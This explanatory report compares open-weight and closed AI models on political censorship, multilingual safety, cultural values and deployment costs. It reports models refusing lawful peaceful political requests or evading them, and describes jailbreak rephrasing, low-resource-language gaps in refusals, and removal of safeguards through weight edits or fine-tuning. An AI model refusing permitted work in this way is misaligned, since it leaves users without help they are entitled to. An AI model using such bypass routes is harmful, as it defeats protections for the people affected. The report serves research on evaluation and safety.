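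Political restrictions can also affect questions about other countries. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) found that when asked about human rights or opposition movements elsewhere, some Chinese models often recited China's official positions instead. Ozerov found that during ordinary tasks, some models inserted terms implying that Taiwan is part of China, and so did OpenAI's latest image model.

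### What the models refuse to help with

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a high refusal rate reflects a model's caution about politics in general. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing one feature at a time. Each request came in three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place, with only the city names and the word for the government changed. Half the requests asked for help organising other people, such as for a petition, and half only for help expressing an opinion. Some supported the government and others opposed it.

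The table shows how often models refused these requests in English.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place | Organising others | Expressing an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| Four closed American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

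General caution can't explain a gap of 62 percentage points between requests that differ only in their setting. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when asked about Chinese cities, it redirected the user to official channels.

Refusals by the Chinese models also rose by 27 points when a request involved organising people, and by 15 when it involved opposing the government. Even when the activity supported the government, the models refused 23.6% of requests to express an opinion and 53.7% of requests to organise others. Research on Chinese social media had found a similar pattern, in which censors tolerate much criticism but suppress posts that could bring people together. The models were less selective, however, and refused 42% of requests that only expressed criticism. Most of them could distinguish criticism from organising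 when asked to classify the requests, so an inability to do so doesn't explain the broad refusals.

In Chinese, the gap between requests about China and requests about other countries was about 42 points smaller. But part of the restriction had shifted from open refusal to evasion. About 23% of the Chinese-language political answers avoided the task without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. A study that counts only explicit refusals would therefore overstate how helpful the models are in Chinese.

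Liu and colleagues tested models through hosted services and counted blocks by a provider's filter as refusals, so their figures don't show how much censorship would remain in a downloaded model. Their Chinese group also includes Doubao, which ByteDance offers as a closed service. Doubao was the only model that sometimes refused even to classify the requests, which is more evidence that Chinese censorship doesn't depend on open weights.

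American models' refusal rates also varied with the setting, rising from zero for a foreign democracy to 22.9% for China. These refusals may have been intended to protect users from the risks of organising there, but a Chinese citizen still gets less help. Fortune (2026) reports that in tests by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, American models sometimes applied authoritarian countries' speech restrictions to users outside those countries.

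### When censorship looks like caution

A model that avoids political subjects can score well on a safety test without recognising anything harmful. Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *InfoOps Bench*, which tests whether models will help spread state propaganda. They asked models to write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed media. A model's integrity score is the share of its responses that neither repeat the claim at full strength nor make it more harmful.

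Moonshot's Kimi K3 came fourth of 17 models with an integrity score of about 75%, behind three Claude models and ahead of all of OpenAI's. To help explain such scores, the researchers added two sets of 50 claims that a model has no good reason to reject. One set contained uncontroversial claims, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics. The other contained factually grounded criticisms of China, such as that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. The table shows how often selected models wrote the posts.

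| Model | Developer's country | Kind | State-backed claims | Uncontroversial claims | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | China | Open-weight | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | Open-weight | 62% | 96% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | Open-weight | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| GLM-5.2 | China | Open-weight | 76% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemma 4 31B | US | Open-weight | 78% | 97% | 97% |
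| GPT-5.6 Sol | US | Closed | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | US | Closed | 13% | 70% | 83% |

If a safety test used the claims critical of China and counted every post a model didn't write as a success, DeepSeek V4 Flash would score 82% and Claude Opus 5 would score 17%. DeepSeek would look much safer because it suppressed accurate information.

Censorship can also raise the score on a test that mixes subjects. Suppose a model can't recognise harmful claims at all, but avoids China-related subjects as V4 Flash does. If a fifth of a test's harmful claims touch on those subjects, the share of posts it writes is:

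(0.8 × 96%) + (0.2 × 18%) = 80.4%

Its integrity score would be 19.6% with the censorship and 4% without it, although the model is equally able to detect harm in both cases.

Quelle and colleagues conclude that censorship accounts for part of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's integrity scores. They don't measure how much, and for DeepSeek it may be modest. Its V4 Flash model wrote posts for 67% of the state-backed claims, so whatever blocked criticism of China didn't block most of the propaganda. Chinese state media also have little reason to publish the kind of claim these models avoid. Moonshot's Kimi K3 questioned or corrected 74% of the state-backed claims, so some of its caution seems genuine.

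Kimi K3's result also includes blocks by Moonshot's service, which rejected 55 of the 200 prompts that used claims critical of China. A person running the model on their own machine would avoid those blocks. Some of the remaining failures may come from the weights, but the researchers couldn't separate the effects of training from those of filters. They also tested only in English, so GLM-5.2's good result doesn't show that the model would write the same posts in Chinese.

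A model that often refuses political requests can still be easy to misuse. Liu and colleagues used an automated attack to rephrase a separate set of requests that would serve authoritarian politics. In English, the Chinese models then helped with 74.5% of the requests they had first refused.

### What derived models keep

Some companies use Chinese models only indirectly, by training another model on their outputs, which is called distillation. The AI company CTGT tested whether censorship survives this process, as Albergotti (2026) reported in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, then compared answers to 152 pairs of questions. Each pair had one question about China and one about a similar subject elsewhere. For example, CTGT paired the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor,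 the Soviet famine in Ukraine.

*Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, a post by CTGT's founder under the username cgorlla, compares DeepSeek with gpt-oss models distilled from it. AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 100, and DeepSeek's scores on the core political questions differed by 45 points between Chinese and non-Chinese subjects. The distilled models stayed within one point of the original gpt-oss models. DeepSeek said there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while a model distilled from it said evidence showed that the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

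This result is reassuring for a company that uses a Chinese model to teach an American one a narrow skill. It is weak evidence about other cases, because the training material contained nothing sensitive about China and the two models started from different weights. Earlier research found that a teacher model can pass traits to a student through unrelated data mainly when both start from the same weights. CTGT plans to test a Chinese teacher with a Chinese student next.

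Ko cites earlier work in which R1's censorship did pass to models distilled from it. The two findings are compatible because DeepSeek built some of its distilled models on Qwen, so they may have kept Qwen's censorship as well as learning R1's. Someone who fine-tunes Qwen for customer service also starts with its political training and can't assume that unrelated data will remove it.

Deliberately removing the censorship seems to work better. In October 2026, Interpretic AI released an altered version of Qwen3.8-27B. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, the original censored its answers to 98 of 113 sensitive questions in Chinese, and the altered model censored four. Another company, Hirundo, reported that its changes to a Qwen coding model cut censored or propagandistic answers from 46.6% to 4.0% on its own 500-question test.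 Both companies publish the models they tested, and no independent group had repeated the measurements by 1 November.

An uncensored answer can still be wrong, as Interpretic acknowledges. Removing a refusal doesn't supply facts that were missing from the training data. An official line can also be harder to remove than a refusal because it may appear in many kinds of answer. Ozerov found that some altered Qwen models leaned less towards China, but that the original lean could reappear.

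### Who gets the corrected version

Supporters of open weights can fairly argue that outsiders can find and reduce this bias. With a closed model, outsiders can't easily tell whether the bias comes from the model itself or an external filter, and they can't publish a corrected copy. A company that dislikes a closed service's political slant can add its own instructions or switch suppliers, but deeper changes depend on the developer.

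Versions with refusals removed exist, but CTGT's founder, cgorlla, says they "are not the default choice for most users or enterprises", though without giving figures. Many people do alter the weights, since Qwen's ecosystem includes more than 300,000 derived models, according to Rai. But someone who trains Qwen to write better code has no particular reason to test what it says about Tiananmen.

One company's choice of model can affect all its customers. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that Airbnb and Uber use Qwen. Such a company could test the model in its customers' languages and correct it once for everyone. It could first try something simpler, such as telling the model it is deployed in the United States, which Ozerov found generally reduced Chinese models' lean. The possibility of correction makes little difference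 to an individual who downloads the standard version and doesn't notice the bias.

Open weights therefore let people remove political censorship, but this mainly helps those with the knowledge and motivation to do it. The same freedom weakens safety because, as Albergotti points out, people who can remove censorship so easily can remove other guardrails too.

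## Languages and cultures

A Chinese model can censor more or less depending on the language of the question. Safeguards against dangerous requests also vary by language, so a model that refuses such a request in English may answer it in Swahili. Reliable refusals in a language don't ensure that the model's other answers suit the people who speak it. For example, a model could refuse every dangerous request in Hindi and still advise Indian users according to American values.

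### Why refusals weaken outside English

Models learn from far more text in English than in most other languages, and developers also write most of their refusal training in English. Researchers call languages with plenty of training text "high-resource" and those with little "low-resource". Refusals learned in English carry over to another language only if the model processes a harmful request in much the same way in both.

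*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) examined where safety fails in 23 languages. Models refused fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages but still answered harmless ones, so poor comprehension can't fully explain the drop in refusals.

The paper then tested whether the models' internal activity distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. It measured this with AUC, here the chance that a random harmful request gets a higher internal "harm score" than a random harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. AUC was above 0.85 for most languages, but in several cases a high AUC came with a low refusal rate, meaning the models often failed to refuse harmful requests even though their internal activity distinguished them from harmless ones.

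The likely reason is that harm scores were smaller in low-resource languages. Consider a hypothetical model that refuses any request with a harm score above 0.5. In English, harmful requests score about 0.9 and harmless ones about 0.1. In Swahili, harmful requests score 0.4 and harmless ones 0.05. The Swahili scores still separate harmful from harmless requests, but the model answers both because neither score reaches 0.5. If real models work this way, developers may be able to strengthen the existing signal instead of teaching the model what is harmful in every language.

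Refusal directions are patterns of internal activity that researchers can use to make a model refuse more or less. They may not work when taken from the languages with the weakest safeguards. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik to an earlier test of these directions, using an open-weight Qwen model. Directions from languages in which the model already refused at least fairly well also worked in most others, but those from the worst-protected languages did not reliably change refusals in any language.

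### Safety tests in other languages

In 2025, government AI institutes from nine members of an international network tested two models in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks, and human annotators then judged whether each answer was acceptable (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*).

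The two models were Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B, but they appear in the published results only as Model A and Model B. On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Results in other languages tended to be slightly worse than in English but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results, so the choice of model mattered about as much as the language.

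Both models were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. Japanese and Korean have plenty of training text, so a lack of text can't explain all the weak results. English wasn't always the safest language. On privacy, its acceptability rate was below the best language's by about 8% for Model A and about 14% for Model B.

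Both models have open weights, so the exercise did not measure an open-closed difference in any of the ten languages. A later joint exercise tested two models as agents in nine languages, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) explains that the main purpose of this later exercise was to improve testing methods, not to compare models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no published joint exercise after that one.

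The multilingual exercise also showed how easily such tests go wrong. The institutes had another model judge the same answers, and it disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. In the most common type of disagreement, the judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. Translation caused other problems. One prompt tested respect for copyright using T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian team judging the Cantonese answers pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada.

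A smaller test found a clearer gap. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) gave Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B the same 75 harmful prompts in six languages. None of the English answers was unsafe, but 35 of the 375 answers (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog were. Rates ranged from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. If the true English rate were also 9.3%, the chance of 75 safe answers in a row would be below 0.1%. The exact rates are less certain because small models did both the translating and the judging.

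Earlier researchers had found a gap in GPT-4 in late 2023, and the paper describes this one as what remains after two more years of multilingual safety training. Closed models have therefore had the same kind of weakness, but the tests of GPT-4 and Llama are too far apart in time to show which kind of model is safer today in a language such as Bengali.

A lower refusal rate doesn't always mean that a model gives more harmful help. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) compared refusals in English and Somali for four open-weight models. For three of them, most of the Somali answers were incoherent, off-topic or otherwise impossible to classify. These answers aren't refusals, but they are also of little use to a criminal. The danger could grow as models improve at Somali, unless they also get better at refusing harmful requests in it.

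Closed services can add classifiers, but these may have the same weakness. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* cites research in which guardrails built mainly for English became much less accurate on prompts fully adapted to African languages. Anthropic trained its classifiers partly on translated examples, so they may still make its services safer in low-resource languages, but none of these tests measured whether they do.

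### A lean that both kinds share

There is more evidence on values, and it shows that closed and open-weight models lean the same way. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of 15,000 people surveyed in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India with the answers of 21 open and commercial models. Most of the researchers worked at Meta.

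They used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running study of what people in different countries believe. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which prioritize economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which prioritize individual autonomy. For example, a person who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss might want to hear about the support of their faith, or only that healing takes time.

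Each participant chose between several answers to everyday requests. In all five countries, people's preferences varied widely around a balanced middle. The models' English answers were almost all secular and self-expressive, and they matched only 41% of people's preference scores. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models' answers shifted towards traditional and survival values.

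Many of the Americans surveyed didn't share this lean, though people often call it "Western". An American who wants religious comfort may be as badly served as an Indian who does. This fits the earlier finding that both kinds of model cover well under half of Americans' viewpoints.

In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) also found no consistent gap between open and closed models. They gave 17 models descriptions of communities on the discussion site Reddit and asked which of several comments each community would prefer. The open-weight DeepSeek V3 chose correctly 40.3% of the time, GPT-4o 38.6% and Grok 4 37.3%. Guessing would score roughly 25%, since each question had about four options. Models did worse on small communities than on popular ones. Results for Reddit communities don't show how well the models know national cultures.

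Alignment training may contribute to the sameness. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) cites research describing a "cultural data funnel", in which explicit signs of culture become much rarer in the data at later stages of training.

### Regional models that are fluent but foreign

Several countries have responded by building their own models, often by fine-tuning an open-weight model on local-language text. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models reflect local values as well as local language. It compared six Indian models with six global ones, of which only GPT-4o was closed.

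The models first answered ten questions from the World Values Survey, and their answers were plotted on a map of countries' average values. With ordinary prompts, the United States was closer to India on this map than any of the Indian models were, even though those models were built for Indians.

They then used 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ. For each question, they measured how similar the model's spread of answers was to each country's, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated its tilt:

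tilt = (similarity to India − similarity to US) / (1 − similarity between India and US)

If a model's similarity to India is 0.6, its similarity to the United States is 0.7, and the two countries' similarity to each other is 0.5, the tilt is (0.6 − 0.7) / 0.5, or −0.2. A negative tilt is towards the United States. Sarvam-M, the strongest of the Indian models, had an average tilt of −0.22. Asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern, 30% of Indians said "very good" and 17% said "very bad". Sarvam-M put 98% on "very bad", higher than the American public's 63%.

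GPT-4o is missing from this test because the calculation needs a model's internal probabilities. With an open-weight model, outsiders can read them directly.

Regional training also added little knowledge of Indian culture. The table compares four Indian models with the global models they came from, using multiple-choice questions about Indian customs.

| Indian model | Global model it came from | Score before regional training | Score after |
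|---|---|---|---|
| Gajendra 7B | Llama 2 7B | 57% | 45% |
| Airavata 7B | Llama 2 7B | 57% | 52% |
| Aryabhatta 8B | Gemma 7B | 50% | 53% |
| Sarvam-M 24B | Mistral 3.1 24B | 81% | 79% |

Sarvam-M answered 35% of questions about Indian etiquette correctly, compared with 61% for its parent model. In one mistake, it accepted passing the salt with the left hand, which many Indians consider rude.

The problem also appeared in ordinary use. Agarwal and colleagues asked 115 Indians to write short texts, most of them with suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. When the subject was a favourite food or public figure, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. One participant writing about India's Independence Day got a suggestion to celebrate with a barbecue. Telling Sarvam-M that the user was Indian made all of its first suggestions Indian, but the descriptions stayed generic, with phrases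 such as "spices that tell a story".

Agarwal and colleagues blame the training data. Developers of Indian models often translated their instruction data from English, and they added very little data compared with the mostly Western text the models had already been trained on. The models tested are also small, with at most 24 billion parameters, so a larger Indian model trained on more local writing might do better.

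### How PLURAL turns surveys into training data

Three of the researchers behind *Fluent but Foreign* later tried to supply the missing data. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, started from a survey of 156,658 people in 92 countries and turned it into examples that can train a model:

1. They sorted the survey into 59 groups of related questions and kept the 41 that concern how people ought to behave or what goals are worth pursuing.
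2. They chose 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching the country's mix of sex, age and education.
3. For each person and question group, a language model wrote five realistic requests for advice. Each came with an answer that fitted the person's survey responses and one that conflicted with them.
4. A model then expanded both answers to the length of a normal chatbot reply.

In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over dangerous conditions. The preferred answer advises against it and suggests reporting the danger through official channels.

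The researchers report a total of about 500,000 examples, although five examples for each of 41 question groups across 2,000 people would make 410,000. They checked 50 examples by hand and found that 98% reflected the person's survey answers. A few contained cultural mistakes, such as a cannabis shop in Japan.

They then trained separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, with direct preference optimisation on about 18,000 examples per country. To test whether the training carried over to a different measure of culture, they used GLOBE, a study of managers in 62 societies that scores each society on nine dimensions, such as respect for hierarchy and planning for the future. Each model answered 900 dilemmas, and GPT-5 Mini scored every answer from 1 to 7 on the relevant dimension.

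The error on a dimension is the distance between the model's average score and the country's. The overall error is the average of those distances. Here is how it works with three invented dimensions:

| Dimension | Country | Model before training | Error before | Model after training | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying authority | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Planning ahead | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
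| Family loyalty | 6.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Average | | | 1.5 | | 1.1 |

The error falls by 0.4 / 1.5, or about 27%, even though the model gets worse on family loyalty. In the real results, training on PLURAL cut the error by 15.7% for Japan and by 27.7% for India, where it fell from 1.304 to 0.943. But scores for humane orientation got worse on average, and those for gender equality barely changed.

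The measure also doesn't capture disagreement within a country. If half of a model's answers scored 1 and half scored 7, its average would be 4, the same as if every answer scored 4.

The researchers also asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to pick which of two answers was more typical of their country's values, without knowing which model wrote each. The judges preferred the trained model to the original Llama 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the Brazilian result could be chance. The test used the dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so users would probably notice less of a difference in everyday conversations. Most of the Indian and Brazilian judges were young men.

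The five trained models remained much more alike than the five countries are. The average distance between two countries' GLOBE profiles was 0.494, compared with 0.089 between two trained models, so the models kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries. Training directly on the preferred answers raised this to 30%, so some of the loss comes from the training method and not only the data.

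### Survey data compared with human choices

Zhang and colleagues took a different approach with Community Alignment, a dataset in which people choose between models' answers. They had found that models' answers were similar, and if all four answers on offer are secular, a religious person's choice reveals nothing about religion. They therefore asked one model to write several answers at once, with diverse values, which raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%.

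| | PLURAL | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Survey answers that models turned into scenarios | People's choices between models' answers |
| People | 2,000 in 20 countries | 3,603 in five countries |
| Size | About 500,000 examples | 233,319 comparisons |
| Language | English | 66% of comparisons not in English |

PLURAL did better than Community Alignment on the GLOBE test. Training on Community Alignment brought a moderate improvement for India and none for Brazil, although it used more examples than PLURAL for both countries. Indian judges also preferred the PLURAL model, while Brazilian judges were almost evenly split.

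The GLOBE test suits PLURAL, which is designed to isolate values. Community Alignment records what real people want from a chatbot, including preferences that no survey covers. It also includes conversations in Hindi and Portuguese. A model trained on PLURAL's English examples might behave differently in those languages.

### Who rates the answers, and what happens when they disagree

Both datasets record individual differences, but ordinary training often discards them. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how much this matters for safety. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity and four other qualities. The raters disagreed about 85% of the time. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did.

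The researchers then trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the ratings. Models trained on women's ratings became slightly less toxic than those trained on men's. The treatment of disagreement made a larger difference:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
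| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. The larger number of training examples is unlikely to explain much of this difference, because averaging, like majority voting, leaves one rating per answer, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. Requiring full agreement worked poorly, but that result is less informative because the rule discards most of the data.

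Ali and colleagues conclude that including more perspectives made the models safer, although "trade-offs" appears in the paper's title. Their results support this conclusion for toxicity, perhaps because a minority of raters may notice an insult that the majority misses. It may not hold for help with weapons or hacking, which the study didn't test. Keeping every rating also isn't enough to make a model pluralistic, because training still produces one model with one set of tendencies.

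### Adapting an open model to local values

Open weights make this kind of work much easier. Agarwal and colleagues trained each of their country models on a single processor and have published the data. A university in Malaysia could do the same without asking Meta, whereas retraining a closed model depends on its developer.

Users of closed models can ask for a particular perspective. Zhang and colleagues argue that models have already learned about other values, but their default answers don't reflect them. But in the PLURAL tests, telling Llama the user's country cut the error by only 1.4% to 6.3%. Larger closed models may respond better to such a prompt, but the study didn't test any.

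A model trained towards a country's average may also stereotype the people who live there. One Japanese judge wrote that society values harmony, but that they personally put more weight on individual expression. A model that put harmony first in its answers would serve this judge worse than one with no Japanese training. Developers could reduce the risk by letting users choose a perspective instead of inferring it from their location.

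Some local values also conflict with safety training. Where a survey respondent believed that men have more right to a job than women, PLURAL contains answers defending that view. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that existing safety norms explain why the models' scores on gender equality hardly changed. They leave open whether a model that matched a country's views on gender equality would represent its culture or reproduce a harmful bias.

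The training might also weaken refusals. In the Deep Ignorance experiments, fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text was enough to undo one safeguard. Agarwal and colleagues checked that their Brazilian model had kept its general knowledge, and its score on a standard test rose slightly, from 63.2% to 63.7%. That test does not measure whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

This risk is greatest in low-resource languages, where the original model's refusals are already weak. Anyone adapting a model for Swahili speakers should therefore test its refusals in Swahili before and after training. The six-language test of Llama took about two hours on a consumer computer, so even a small team could run a basic check, though it would need Swahili speakers to review the answers.

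## What open weights give in access, and who pays for safety

Open weights leave some safety work, such as testing an adapted model's refusals, to whoever runs the model. This work is easy to overlook because it falls on many organisations, and some never do it.

### What access means in practice

Publishing a model's weights doesn't mean everyone can run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release from access, which also takes equipment, money and skill. Some models run on a laptop, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 needs at least eight machines with eight processors each, according to *Open-weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*, a news digest from NeuronFeed. If those were Nvidia H200s, which *Beyond Release* prices at about $32,000 each, the processors alone would cost around $2 million. Most people who want to use K3 will have to pay a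 hosting company for access, much as they would pay to use Claude.

Those who can run a model themselves get more privacy than a contract with a closed provider can give. A hospital with its own model never sends its records out, so it doesn't have to rely on a provider's promise to protect them, though the records could still be exposed by a break-in at the hospital itself. The model also works without an internet connection.

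Another benefit of open weights, according to AISI, is that no provider can change or retire a model once someone has a copy. A hospital that has spent months checking a model may value being able to keep it more than getting a slightly better successor.

Governments can also cut off a supplier. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would not cover technology that is already public. People abroad could therefore keep using the weights they have, but their access to future versions is less certain because Chinese officials had discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. The draft also exempts access through APIs and websites, while new open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process, so a Chinese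 company might find it easier to sell a hosted service abroad than to publish new weights.

Some open-weight licences set conditions for large companies. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, notes that Kimi K3's licence requires larger companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, and that GLM-5.3's requires a security review for companies above a $10 billion threshold. DeepSeek, Qwen and gpt-oss models have permissive licences. Courts have tested few of the custom terms.

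### Prices and adoption

Open-weight models are usually cheaper than closed ones, but how much cheaper depends on which models a buyer compares. In July 2026, the investor Tunguz (2026) found that the median open-weight frontier model cost about 15% less than GPT-5.2, and the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, about 90% less. Costs varied similarly in AISI's simulated cyberattacks, where a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

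Competition from open models has probably made closed models cheaper too, so even people who have never downloaded a model may have benefited from open weights. Business Standard (2026) reports that Mozilla found the price of GPT-4-level performance had fallen from about $20 per million tokens three years ago to about $0.40 today, and that Mozilla credits open models with much of the drop.

Use of open-weight models has grown quickly. Vercel, a cloud company, runs a gateway that passes requests from applications to many models. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that open-weight models' share of the gateway's tokens rose from 11% in April 2026 to 29% in June, while accounting for under 4% of spending. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* reports that by July they had 36% of tokens and almost 9% of spending.

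Customers still pay far more for closed models when they think the quality is worth it. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that Anthropic accounted for 32% of Vercel's tokens in June and 61% of the spending. Per token, Anthropic's customers paid roughly 14 times as much as users of open-weight models. Vercel's customers are mostly software developers, so hospitals or schools may divide their spending differently.

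### Research that needs the weights

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), analysed 258 papers that needed a model's weights and 137 that used closed models, and sorted the work into eight kinds of use. Five, including compressing a model and merging it with another, were possible only with the weights. Two more, fine-tuning a model and examining its internals, mostly required them. The eighth was prompting, which did not require the weights and made up almost all of the work with closed models.

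About two thirds of the open-model papers involved fine-tuning. Researchers at Ohio State University, for example, fine-tuned several open models on chemistry data, and one of the models beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. Miller and colleagues found that developers of closed models disclose little about how their fine-tuning services work, which limits what scientists can conclude from the results. When a company retires a closed model, nobody can repeat the experiments done on it.

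The CSET team chose papers on research that needed weights, so its figures show how varied this research is but not how much of it would disappear without open models. Losing open models would clearly harm safety research, because the experiments on refusal directions and much of the research on tampering required access to a model's internals. Some of those findings also help closed developers, whose models can have the same weaknesses.

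### A hospital's choice

A public hospital that wants a model to summarise records, draft letters and answer staff questions could use Claude 3.5 Sonnet through Anthropic's API or run DeepSeek V3 on its own server. Both models are now old, but Solaiman and colleagues give early-2025 prices for each, so the comparison is fair.

Claude cost $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million tokens of output. If nine tenths of the hospital's tokens are input, the average price is:

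(0.9 × $3) + (0.1 × $15) = $4.20 per million tokens

DeepSeek V3 needs eight H200 processors, which together cost $256,000. The other figures in the table are assumptions, including $64,000 for the rest of the server and a working life of four years.

| Yearly cost | Claude through the API | DeepSeek V3 on the hospital's server |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $4.20 per million | No charge per token |
| Server | None | $80,000 |
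| Power and repairs | None | $30,000 |
| Engineers to run and secure it | None | $150,000 |
| Screening classifier | Included in the price | $5,000 |
| Monitoring how staff use it | $15,000 | $60,000 |
| Testing in the local language | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Total before tokens | $40,000 | $350,000 |

The hospital has to test both models in its patients' language. The classifier is cheap because a small open one, such as Mistral's Shieldstral, fits on a modest graphics processor. Staff costs make up 60% of the self-hosting bill. A smaller model such as gpt-oss-120b, which fits on one processor, would cut the hardware cost but leave most of the staff cost.

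The two options cost the same when Claude's token charges reach the $310,000 difference:

$310,000 / $4.20 per million = about 74 billion tokens a year

If 2,000 staff each make 20 requests of 3,000 tokens on 250 working days, the hospital uses 30 billion tokens a year. Claude would cost about $166,000 a year, less than half as much as the server. If processing every patient record as well raised usage to 100 billion tokens, Claude would cost $460,000 and self-hosting would be cheaper. Adding a second server, in case the first failed or couldn't keep up, would raise the break-even point to about 100 billion tokens. Halving Claude's price would double the break-even point.

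A hospital could save $90,000 a year on self-hosting by skipping the classifier, monitoring and testing, which would lower the break-even point to 52 billion tokens. A manager under pressure to cut costs would see the saving immediately, but the budget would not show the added risk.

The hospital could also rent the open model. At DeepSeek's own prices, $0.27 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens, 30 billion tokens would cost about $10,600. A classifier, monitoring and testing would add $90,000, for a total of about $101,000, which is less than either of the other options. But patient records would go to a company in China, and a local host might charge more. To beat DeepSeek's prices, the hospital's own server would have to process more than 700 billion tokens a year, probably far more than it could handle.

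For most hospitals, cost is a poor reason to run a model on site, and privacy and control are better ones. Cost can be a good reason for very large users. The payments company Stripe cut its running costs by 73% after moving to open models and now handles 50 million calls a day, according to UC Today. Stripe also cut its fleet of processors to a third of its size, so part of the saving may come from more efficient software.

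### From one developer to many operators

When Anthropic improves a classifier, every customer of its service gets the improvement, but each operator of an open-weight model has to add and update its own protections. theCUBE Research lists managing access keys, keeping audit logs and installing security patches among the routine work involved. An operator without the staff can pay another company to do this work, but then it depends on an outside supplier, which it may have wanted to avoid.

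Much of the work is also duplicated. If 500 hospitals that share a language each spent $25,000 testing the same model, the total would be $12.5 million. A health ministry could test the model once, publish the results and leave each hospital to check only its own changes. Public money could also fund the models themselves. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority.

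Small operators can weaken a model's safeguards without knowing it. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can do this, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which standard tests often missed the damage. A clinic that fine-tuned a model on its own letters might therefore never learn that the model had become more likely to give dangerous advice.

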